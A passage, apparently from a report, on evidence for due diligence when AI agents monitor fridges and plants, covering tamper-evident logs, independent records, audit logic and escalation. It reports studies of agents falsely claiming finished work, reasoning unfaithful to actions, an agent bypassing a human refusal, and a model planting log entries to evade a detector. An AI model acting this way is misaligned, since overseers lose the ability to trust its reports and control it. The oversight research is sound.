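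The protection that a framework could add most easily is a hash chain, which makes a log tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect later changes to it. The harness stores a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry *i*, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches. Recalculating that hash breaks the match at entry 41, and so on to the end of the log. But if the harness never writes an entry, it calculates the next hash from the entries it did write, and the whole chain still matches.

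Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain by adding it to aider and making aider write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, which stated that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs were also incomplete when nobody had interfered with them. Unmodified SWE-agent saved logs with missing tool calls on 19 of its 28 GPT-5.5 runs. The logs omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent. SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected calls containing a setting it did not recognise.

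The log was missing only requests, because the harness did not carry out the refused calls. Those omissions could still matter to a caterer. Suppose an agent asks in one reply to hold back a tray of chicken and to message the manager. The harness refuses both, and the agent then repeats only the first request. The log would not show that the agent had tried to warn the manager.

Among 365 unaltered logs, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. An operator cannot tell from the log itself how often its harness drops entries, but it can find out by comparing the harness's logs with an independent record.

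### What readers noticed

Three AI models answered questions about the logs. With the log, they identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of the original 140 runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the finished code. They were much worse at noticing that somebody had altered a log. The table shows how the AI readers and the human panel judged 115 original logs and an altered copy of each. The last row comes from a different set of logs, the GPT-5.5 runs.

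| Reader or method | Altered logs reported as altered | Original logs wrongly reported as altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with a second writer | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

Gemini found the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything as suspicious. The human panel consisted of volunteers who knew the authors, so professional auditors might have done better.

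Missing entries were particularly hard to notice. The researchers mixed aider's false logs with honest ones and asked two of the models directly whether each log was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted 8 of those 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two kinds apart. The invented sentence was easier to notice because the log contained no test output to go with it. Claude doubted all 14 of those logs, and DeepSeek doubted 11.

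The AI readers also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini put the share at 96% of the passages it cited, when the true figure was 41%. The other two overestimated by 18 and 46 percentage points. An operator that has a second AI or a manager review the agent's log will probably learn about recorded problems, but should not treat the review as independent confirmation.

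### What the second writer caught

Every harness has to exchange messages with a model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers recorded both. One program copied each request to the model and each reply. Another recorded which processes the harness started and which files it changed. Software then compared this outside record with the agent's own log. It classed anything missing from the log as an omission, and any log entry without a match in the outside record as an invention or a change.

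The test on the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was the most convincing because the team had fixed all the comparison rules before those logs existed. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered copies and wrongly flagged none of the 84 originals. It correctly flagged 15 originals from which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. When the team later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, the total rose to 116 of 122 altered copies. The comparison never falsely reported an invented or changed entry in an original log in any of the five formats.

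An earlier test on the DeepSeek runs gave less clear results. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals when the team allowed only the exceptions it had listed in advance. Most of the 37 were flagged for a harmless reason: the harness had logged a final result that it never sent to the model. After the team allowed for such cases, the number fell to one. An operator that installs a comparison like this will probably need some weeks to adjust it before its alarms are useful.

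The researchers then gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to plant false entries that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new wording. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine entry got past the original rules, but a one-line fix stopped this in a second round. In a cold store, a display stuck on its last value produces the same kind of false entry by repeating a genuine reading. The outside record needs to include a count of the readings and a separate time or number for each, so that one reading cannot be used to support twenty log entries.

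In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the log, so the copied messages also showed a pass. The outside record of processes still held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. That record exposed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. If a caterer's harness replaced 12°C with 3.8°C, the model supplier's copy would also show 3.8°C, and only the sensor's own record would reveal the change.

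### From software to cold stores

These were short programming tasks, and the results may not apply to a kitchen or a treatment plant. In software, nearly everything that matters passes through a computer that can record it. In a cold store, the same arrangement could prove that the harness requested the reading of probe 4 and received 3.8°C, but not that the probe was accurate or that the chicken was as cold as the air around it. The study also tested no commercial kitchen systems, so it does not show how often one would drop entries.

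The outside record also belonged to the people who ran the agents. The study assumes they were honest, but a prosecutor may suspect that an accused business rewrote both records. The model supplier's copy helps because the business cannot change it. OpenAI's stored copies matched the outside record exactly for all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. But for the two harnesses that the team added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An operator that plans to rely on its supplier's copies should try to retrieve some before it needs them.

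The core of the arrangement took about 230 lines of code, plus some rules for each log format, and it delayed each model call by about a thousandth of a second. The stored data took up nearly three times as much space as the logs. An operator could hardly call that too burdensome, but courts also consider what is normal in an industry, and the operator could fairly reply that none of the sixteen frameworks included a second writer. That reply is weaker for temperatures, because a sensor company may already keep its own copy of the readings and independent temperature loggers are ordinary equipment.

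### When a claim about an agent can be checked

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses logic to explain what the experiments found. A claim about an agent is auditable if its author has specified four things before anyone checks it:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
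- the rule for reaching a verdict

"Every fridge was checked every ten minutes" does not meet this definition. A better version would be "From 10 p.m. on 28 February 2027 until 8 a.m. the next day, the agent read the probe in every fridge on the premises, as version 3 of the monitoring plan required, with no more than ten minutes between one reading and the next." The limit on the time between readings matters because readings at 1:00 and 1:19 fall in successive ten-minute periods but are 19 minutes apart. The caterer would also have to name its records, such as its own log, the sensor company's request log and a list of fridges.

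The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured everything relevant and that all of it complied. It is *contradicted* if the records show even one breach. If the breach is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain that item must be complete for that period. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

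Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented law-firm-style example, in which an agent may email a document to an outsider only with a person's prior approval. In one episode, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail server shows four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the auditor cannot decide whether the agent broke the rule.

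### The proof, applied to the fridges

The central proof starts with two possible histories of the same night that leave identical records. The claim is true in the first and false in the second. A rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a rule that never makes a mistake must answer "undecidable".

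The proof assumes that the people running the agent may leave things out of their log but never record an action that did not happen. It also assumes that an independent writer, outside their control, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that they cannot alter or forge its records. Finally, it assumes that if the writer recorded an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it. Zhao has not tried the method on real agents.

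In the email example, a breach is something extra that happened, namely an email without approval. The fridge claim fails when something did not happen, so the pairs of histories look a little different:

- **The gap.** The caterer's log has no entries from ten past one until just before five. In one history the agent read every probe during those hours, and in the other it read none. The log is the same.
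- **The thirteenth fridge.** The log contains regular readings from twelve fridges all night. In one history the premises have twelve fridges. In the other a thirteenth arrived in January and nobody added it to the agent's list. The log is again the same.
- **The invented reading.** There are only twelve fridges and the log has no gaps. In one history the agent read probe 4 at ten past two and received 3.8°C. In the other there was no reading and the harness wrote 3.8°C anyway.

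Zhao's assumptions rule out invented readings, so a full log would support the claim if the clock were accurate and the list of fridges reliable. But aider's 14 false sentences show that a harness can be made to record an invented entry, and a frozen display can have much the same effect by accident. Without the assumption that readings can't be invented, even a log that looks perfect leaves the claim undecidable.

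An independent record can show which history in each pair happened. A complete request log from the sensor company would contradict the claim if it contained no requests between ten past one and five. If it contained a request to every probe every ten minutes, the gap was only in the caterer's log. Invoices or an insurer's inventory could reveal the thirteenth fridge. If the sensor company's server was also down that night, the claim stays undecidable.

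### Three conditions for support

By the same reasoning, the evidence must meet three conditions before a careful auditor can call a claim supported. Meeting them does not guarantee support, since the agent might be able to bypass the independent writer.

**The evidence must cover every relevant action.** If a breach could have happened without changing any independent record, the operator's own log cannot support the claim, however detailed it is. The independent writer must record at a point every action passes through, as a mail server does for emails. For Zhao's purposes, another department of the same firm can count as independent. A court may want more distance, and the Canadian provision on records stored by others requires that the party offering them did not control the storage.

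**When the policy requires someone's approval, the record must tie that approval to the exact action.** Suppose a manager must approve the release of any tray that has been above 8°C. "Manager confirmed" in the agent's log is poor evidence, because the agent's own system wrote it and it does not identify the tray. A separate system should record, before the release, that the manager approved tray 14, from a named batch, for a named customer. One approval can cover a list of trays, so the manager does not have to approve each one separately. If the whole kitchen shares one login, the record cannot show who approved anything. Even a perfect record does not show what the manager understood.

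**The log must be complete as well as unaltered.** A hash chain helps show that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. It helps more if another company regularly stores the latest hash, because an operator that holds the only copy can rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain. Neither measure reveals whether the harness failed to record a relevant event. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes a signed record format for agents and warns that a valid signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true.

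### Agents' reports of their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test to a claim that every fridge was checked, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review collections of files and checked the tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. The standard was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as read. Each model's context window was large enough to hold all the files.

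In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In both model families compared, better models' incomplete reviews were no less likely to be misleading. Instructing an agent to divide the work among several copies of the model led to more complete reviews, but at least 83% of those that stayed incomplete were misleading.

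The false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that the review still had to be finished.

These rates are probably too high for a cold store, where reading twelve probes is a simple job. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Results from ordinary use are less extreme but still poor. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

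They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. More than two-thirds overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent ran a checking tool, kept only the line stating that the tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean." The line proved that the check had run but didn't show whether it had found problems. In another case, the agent reported that its repair was live and healthy, but the healthy system was still running the old version. A kitchen agent would make a similar mistake if it treated a reply from a probe as proof that the fridge was cold.

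*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 679 user complaints about failures in which an agent had misreported its own actions, about 10% of the total. In another 213, about 3%, the agent misdescribed the state of the system it was working in. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents do this overall.

An operator can catch many false reports automatically. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the problem with two values. φ_exec is 1 if the agent completed the task as required and 0 if it did not, and φ_report is 1 if the agent's report claims that it did. A false report of completion is any case where

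φ_exec < φ_report

For the fridges, the harness can work out φ_exec by looking for intervals longer than ten minutes, and hold back any summary that claims more than the readings show. Less exact claims need a more flexible check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Both methods check summaries against the log, so they cannot detect a false log.

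### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and operators may want to offer that text as the reason for a decision. Research is divided on whether the text can be trusted for this purpose.

Some experiments suggest that a model writes its reasoning after it has already decided, so the reasoning can't explain the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would call a tool. The program could do this with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite choice, the choice changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.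 *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises work from 2025 which found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

Other experiments show that a model's written reasoning can affect what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took 396 pairs of decisions with different actions and inserted the reasoning from one decision into the other. The model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action that matched the actual situation. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a weaker effect in two small models that had to move files. When given reasoning written for an unlocked file, one model moved a locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other did so in 41 of 104.

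These results are compatible, because a model may lean towards an action from the start and still be swayed by text that favours a different one. Task difficulty also seems to matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and can otherwise be a performance that continues after the model has settled on one. Comparing 3.8°C with a limit of 5°C takes no working out, so an explanation of that decision is probably weak evidence of how the agent made it. An explanation of how an agent rescheduled six deliveries around a broken freezer may be stronger evidence.

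*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. A log might therefore contain sincere-looking reasoning that correctly describes the danger, followed by a decision to release the food. The operator would find that hard to explain to a magistrate.

Tests are better evidence of what drives an agent's decisions. The operator can give the agent the same situation a few hundred times with a reading of 3.8°C and a few hundred times with 12°C, changing nothing else. If the agent nearly always releases the tray at 3.8°C and never does at 12°C, the temperature reading affects its choice, whatever the accompanying text contains. This shows that the business had grounds to trust the agent with the job, though it does not prove why the agent released one particular tray.

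### Formal support and the balance of probabilities

Under Zhao's method, an auditor can call a claim "supported" only if it is true in every history that fits the records and the assumptions, including unlikely ones. A business proving due diligence only has to meet the balance of probabilities, so a court can accept a claim that the auditor would have to call undecidable.

Suppose the caterer tested its system for three months with independent loggers. During the test, the harness's log had ten gaps, and the agent kept reading the probes through eight of them. If nothing distinguishes the gap on the night of the chicken from those ten, that suggests about an 80% chance that the readings took place. Ten gaps is a small sample, and a court may want evidence about that particular night, such as the supplier's bill for model calls or a normal temperature when the log resumed. Together with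 the test results, such evidence could be enough to prove that the readings took place. With neither, the caterer would have little to support its case.

The word "every" can nevertheless make a claim hard to prove even on the balance of probabilities. Twelve fridges need about 720 readings in a ten-hour night. If each reading had a 99.9% chance of taking place, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be

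0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.49

The claim would narrowly fail, although each reading was almost certain. Real failures tend to cluster, so a perfect night is more likely than this, but the caterer would still be promising more than the law requires, which is all reasonable precautions. A system that misses one reading in a thousand may well be reasonable if food warms slowly and someone learns about longer gaps.

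For the same reason, a contradicted claim need not defeat the defence. One late reading disproves "every ten minutes" without showing that the business was careless, though a caterer that had put the claim on its website would face a difficult cross-examination. A supported claim may not be enough either, because, as Zhao notes, a verdict concerns only the stated policy and does not decide legal liability. If the chicken was undercooked, the caterer could prove that it followed its monitoring plan and still be convicted.

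## Escalation records: showing that a warning reached someone who acted

A log that proves the agent read every fridge on time can also help to convict the caterer. If a fridge went over its temperature limit at ten past two and the chicken still went out to the vans at six, the precautions failed even though the monitoring worked. In *R. v. Courtaulds Fibres Canada*, an Ontario pollution case from 1992, the judge said that due diligence requires "a high standard of awareness and decisive, prompt, and continuing action", but not superhuman efforts. The agent's readings are at most evidence of awareness. To prove action, the operator needs an escalation record, which shows that a problem went to a responsible person, when it did, what that person replied and what happened next.

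### The steps of an escalation

Suppose probe 9 in the caterer's cold store reads 9°C at 2:10 a.m., above the 8°C limit. The agent texts the night manager, who tells a driver to move the chicken to another fridge. Any of these steps can fail, so each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The reading, the limit and the time | Whether the probe was accurate |
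| Message sent | The exact text, with the messaging company's record | Whether it arrived |
| Message received | A delivery receipt from the manager's phone | Whether anybody looked at it |
| Message understood | A reply that names the fridge and the response | What the manager really thought |
| Decision | The manager's instruction and the time | Whether it was a sensible decision |
| Action | The driver's entry, or a command and the equipment's reply | Whether it solved the problem |
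| Result | Later temperatures, and a count of the trays moved | Whether the food was already unsafe |
| No reply | The expired deadline, the next person contacted and the default action | Why the manager did not answer |

The intervals between the steps show whether the action was prompt. If the message went out at 2:11, the manager replied at 2:50 and the driver moved the trays at 3:05, most of the delay came from waking the manager. A louder ringtone or a second contact might fix that. A business that noticed the delay in March and had done nothing about it by June would have trouble proving "continuing action".

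As with approvals, no record can prove that the manager understood the warning, but the caterer can get better evidence by requiring a reply that states what the manager is doing about it. A manager can tap "OK" without reading the warning, but a reply such as "Moving 14 trays from fridge 9 to fridge 3" shows that the manager read the fridge number and chose a response.

The operator also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody replies. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, lets an agent send a question with a list of possible answers and a default that applies after a set time. For food, the default should be to hold the trays, since a default of releasing them would treat a sleeping manager's silence as approval. The protocol also records the handover at the end of a shift, including unresolved problems, and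 the next person has to accept it. Without that step, the night manager may assume that the morning manager has seen the alarm.

### How alarms overwhelm the people who receive them

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent hours trying to bring it back under control. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the blast, about one every two and a half seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings, along with screens that gave no overview of the process.

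A log of those eleven minutes could have proved that the system sent 275 warnings, but it would have been poor evidence that anyone had a fair chance to act on the important ones.

Engineers have since agreed on rough limits for alarm rates. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide, EEMUA 191, which recommends that an operator receive on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The article also quotes a count of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant. The guide is for industrial control rooms, but a manager watching many kitchens at night does a similar job.

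Suppose one manager covers 40 of the caterer's kitchens. Each has 12 probes, and an agent reads every probe every five minutes for ten hours:

40 × 12 × 120 = 57,600 readings

If only one reading in a thousand causes a false alarm, the manager receives about 58 false alarms in a ten-hour night. That is roughly one every ten minutes, so false alarms alone use up the guide's whole allowance. If two fridges fail that night and each causes one alarm, about 3% of the alarms are genuine. At five minutes per alarm, the false ones take nearly five hours. If one reading in a hundred caused a false alarm, the manager would receive 576 of them, which would take 48 hours to handle.

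The agent could wait for two high readings in a row before sending an alarm. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 17 nights. In practice errors cluster, because a door propped open for a delivery can produce several high readings, so the caterer should measure the effect in a trial. The agent could also group alarms by kitchen, since a power cut in one kitchen could set off all 12 probes and exceed the guide's limit for an upset. One message about the whole kitchen would be enough, but the log should still keep all 12 readings.

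HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that needs the operator's attention and response. By that definition, a notice that a probe's battery is at 40% isn't an alarm and belongs in the morning report. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have time to carry out their response before the situation gets worse. If a failing fridge warms by 2°C an hour and it takes 45 minutes to wake a manager and move the food, an alarm for an 8°C limit has to go off by 6.5°C. A caterer that recorded this calculation could explain its alarm setting in court.

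### Whether agents raise the alarm when they should

An agent has to decide which doubtful cases deserve a person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that its decision is right, *c*ₗ the cost of involving a person and *c*ᵥᵥ the cost of a wrong decision. The agent should escalate when *p* is below

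τ = 1 − *c*ₗ / *c*ᵥᵥ

If waking the manager costs £20 and releasing unsafe chicken costs £20,000, τ is 0.999. The agent should wake the manager unless it is at least 99.9% sure the chicken is safe.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight older models had very different thresholds for escalating a decision. They asked the models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and gave them a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the likely accuracy was 53%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, escalated half the time when it was 91%. A model's size did not predict how cautious it was. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation.

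GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% when the researchers told it that a mistake carried four times the penalty of escalating and let it reason for longer. A small model trained to work out the penalties made almost no mistakes when it had the hint about accuracy. Without that hint, which an agent in a cold store would seldom have, it made up an accuracy figure and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

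*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested agents on tasks with necessary information missing. Agents succeeded in 75% to 89% of cases when given complete information, but in only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for help. Field data are more encouraging. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification on the hardest tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, which repeats the AI company's own figures. However, these figures only count how often the agent asks and don't show whether it asks for the information it needs.

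On this evidence, a caterer should have the harness, not the model, send the alarm whenever a reading passes the limit. The model can add warnings but never cancel one. To test the model's judgment, the caterer can feed it known faults, such as a temperature that rises slowly but stays within the limit, and record how many it reports.

The content of the message matters too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) assessed the reports that programming agents wrote when something blocked their work. Nearly all of them named the obstacle and requested what the agent needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done. In a cold store, an agent could warn clearly about fridge 9 but leave out the six trays already on a van. A form with compulsory fields for food released, food held and checks still to do would make the omission obvious.

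### People who approve without looking

Many operators will plan to have a person approve each important action, but these approvals may be weak evidence of care because people often approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's requests for permission to carry out single actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. Partway through each session with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

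Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the automatic check would replace most of these requests. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and a night manager might be more careful with real food. But other work points the same way. Among 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effect clear. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can come more from tiredness and deadlines than from trust.

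Better screens help somewhat. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. Some requests looked harmless alone but broke the user's instructions when combined with earlier steps. For instance, an agent asked to send an approved auditor a file that it had built from data the user had forbidden it to share. The volunteers saw one of four screens:

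| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The data are too uncertain to show whether the final step, from the log to the stated effect, made a difference. Even with the best screen, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and a typical decision took twice as long as with the short description. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and with more confidence, but no more accurately.

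When a caterer's agent asks a manager to "release tray 14", it should therefore show the rule and the tray's history with the request: "Tray 14 spent 50 minutes above 8°C in fridge 9. Releasing it would send it to the school order." The log should record the screen exactly as the manager saw it and how long the manager took to answer. If it shows 60 approvals in 60 seconds, it is evidence that the operator did not take reasonable care.

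*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers by slipping known failures into the requests and counting how many they catch. A caterer could insert two fictitious warm trays a week and set the harness so that nothing leaves the store if the manager approves one. A year of results would be far better evidence of real supervision than 20,000 approvals. Each test needs a clear correct answer, because reviewers can disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

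### Approving each action or a defined batch

Approving a list of 60 trays once, rather than each tray separately, leaves a manager more attention for the trays that need it. Zhao argues that approving every action separately may encourage people to defer to the machine. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher figure does not prove that they spot more dangers.

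Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that rules set in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of an agent's unrequested activity than approving actions one by one. The study had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action as it came up. Another set standing rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

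The main reason was that people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when the request came. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Yan's result is only indirect evidence against batches, because a batch lists known items, while a standing rule covers actions nobody has seen yet. It is still a good reason to make the batch narrow and its conditions firm. The manager might approve 57 named trays for release before 7 a.m., if each has stayed below 5°C, and look at the other three individually. The harness would check the condition again as each tray leaves and block any that no longer meets it. If the manager could release blocked trays without examining them,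 the weakness Yan found would return.

### Who has to be told

A warning may need to go beyond the night manager. Under *Bata*, directors have to react themselves when they learn that a system has failed, so an operator needs a written rule for which events to report to the board. A single warm fridge would not normally need reporting, but a month in which a quarter of the night alarms went unanswered should be reported.

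Some warnings must also reach a regulator. An American factory that discharges into a public treatment works can use the upset defence only if it notifies the works and the supervising authority within 24 hours of "becoming aware" of the upset. According to the text on FindLaw, the notice must give the cause, the exact dates and times or the expected duration, and the steps taken to end the problem and stop it recurring. If the factory notifies them by telephone, it must send a written version within five days.

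The regulation does not say whether a company becomes aware of the upset when its agent detects it or when a person reads the alarm. If the agent detects it at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the manager opens the message at 8 a.m. on Monday, 54 hours have passed and the defence may already be lost. It is safer to count from the agent's detection, and to keep the regulator's acknowledgement with the time of the call.

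A company can sometimes avoid liability when an employee fails to report. Mondaq's *Robust environmental management system serves to fully absolve defendant* describes an Ontario case in which a chemical from ControlChem's site reached a creek in 2012 and made the water acidic enough to kill fish. Prosecutors charged the company and an employee, Mr Silva, with the discharge and with failing to report it "forthwith". Silva knew that he had to report spills. The court acquitted the company because its system was thorough and well documented and it could not reasonably have foreseen what he did after "twenty years of outstanding performance". An agent that has run for only a few months has no such history. If tests showed that the agent sometimes failed to escalate, its operator could hardly argue that another failure was unforeseeable.

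### Authority to stop

A warning does little good if the person or agent that has it cannot stop the danger. Besides a report, the regulation on upsets requires a factory whose treatment fails to limit its production or discharges as far as necessary to stay within the standards until it restores treatment or has an alternative. According to HSE, staff at Milford Haven tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

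An operator therefore has to decide what the agent may stop by itself. Holding a tray of chicken does little harm and is easy to reverse, so there is little reason to make the agent wait for permission. Closing a valve can be dangerous, since liquid that cannot leave one vessel may overfill another. Engineers should decide beforehand which valves an agent may close, and in what order. It also makes sense to give an agent more power to stop than to restart. For example, it could put food on hold at any time, but only a named manager could release it.

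The people on duty need similar authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause its work and withdraw its access to tools. The agent must also be unable to get around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If a manager refuses to release tray 14, the harness should block every way of releasing it, including under a new label or in a different van.

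The log should show which powers the agent had that night, each use of them and the result. For a valve, the result should include a flow meter reading, because Milford Haven's control system reported the wrong valve position. If the agent could have stopped sales and did not, the log should identify the rule that applied and the readings the harness compared with it. If the agent had no power to stop sales, managers should have recorded why they withheld it and who could stop sales instead. If someone overrode a hold because the vans were late, the record should include that person's name, the reason they gave and the temperature on the screen at the time.

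## A full set of records, worked through for a kitchen, a worksite and a treatment plant

No court or regulator appears to have listed the records an operator needs when an AI agent makes the checks. The table below is a proposal based on the statutes, cases and experiments described so far. A court could accept less or require more.

Some rows have firmer legal backing than others. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), which applies to an English kitchen, requires a hazard analysis, limits, monitoring, corrective actions, regular verification and records of each. It does not mention a second writer or the version of a model. The rows on those two points rest on experiments and on inference from decided cases.

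| Record | Fact it proves | Who writes it | When | What its absence would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before operation** | | | | |
| Hazard analysis | Which dangers the business knew about, and which ones the agent cannot detect | A manager, with expert help if needed | Before first use and after any change in the work | Nobody may have considered the danger that caused the harm |
| Limits and their sources | Why the alarm is set where it is | A named manager | When the limit is set or changed | The agent may have compared good readings with a wrong figure |
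| Tests of the agent and harness | That managers had grounds to trust this version | The person who ran the tests | Before first use and after each update | The business trusted the system on the supplier's word |
| Rejected alternatives | That managers considered doing more, and why they did not | The manager who decided | On the day of the decision | A court may assume that nobody thought of the missing precaution |
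| Duties and powers | Who answers alarms, and what the agent may release or stop | A senior manager | Before first use and at each change of staff | The business cannot link the system to the care of its managers |
| **During operation** | | | | |
| Versions in force | Which model, instructions and settings were running | The harness, with a copy stored elsewhere | At each change | The test results may describe a different system |
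| Check record | The value found, the instrument, the limit and the result | The harness | As each reading arrives | The operator may be unable to prove that the check took place |
| Second record | That the log includes every check and no invented ones | A sensor, meter or outside company | At the time of each event | The log is only the operator's own word |
| Comparison of the two | That somebody looked for gaps and acted on them | A separate program, and a named reviewer | Before the business relies on the result | The business held the truth and did not know it |
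| Calibration | That the instrument was accurate | The person or laboratory that tested it | At fixed intervals | Every reading may share the same error |
| Actions and approvals | What the agent did, who allowed it and what resulted | The harness, the approval system and a separate instrument | Approval before the action, result after it | Nobody can connect a reading with a tray, a machine or a discharge |
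| **After a fault** | | | | |
| Escalation record | That a warning reached a person who replied | The messaging company and the person who replied | At each step | The business may have known of the danger and ignored it |
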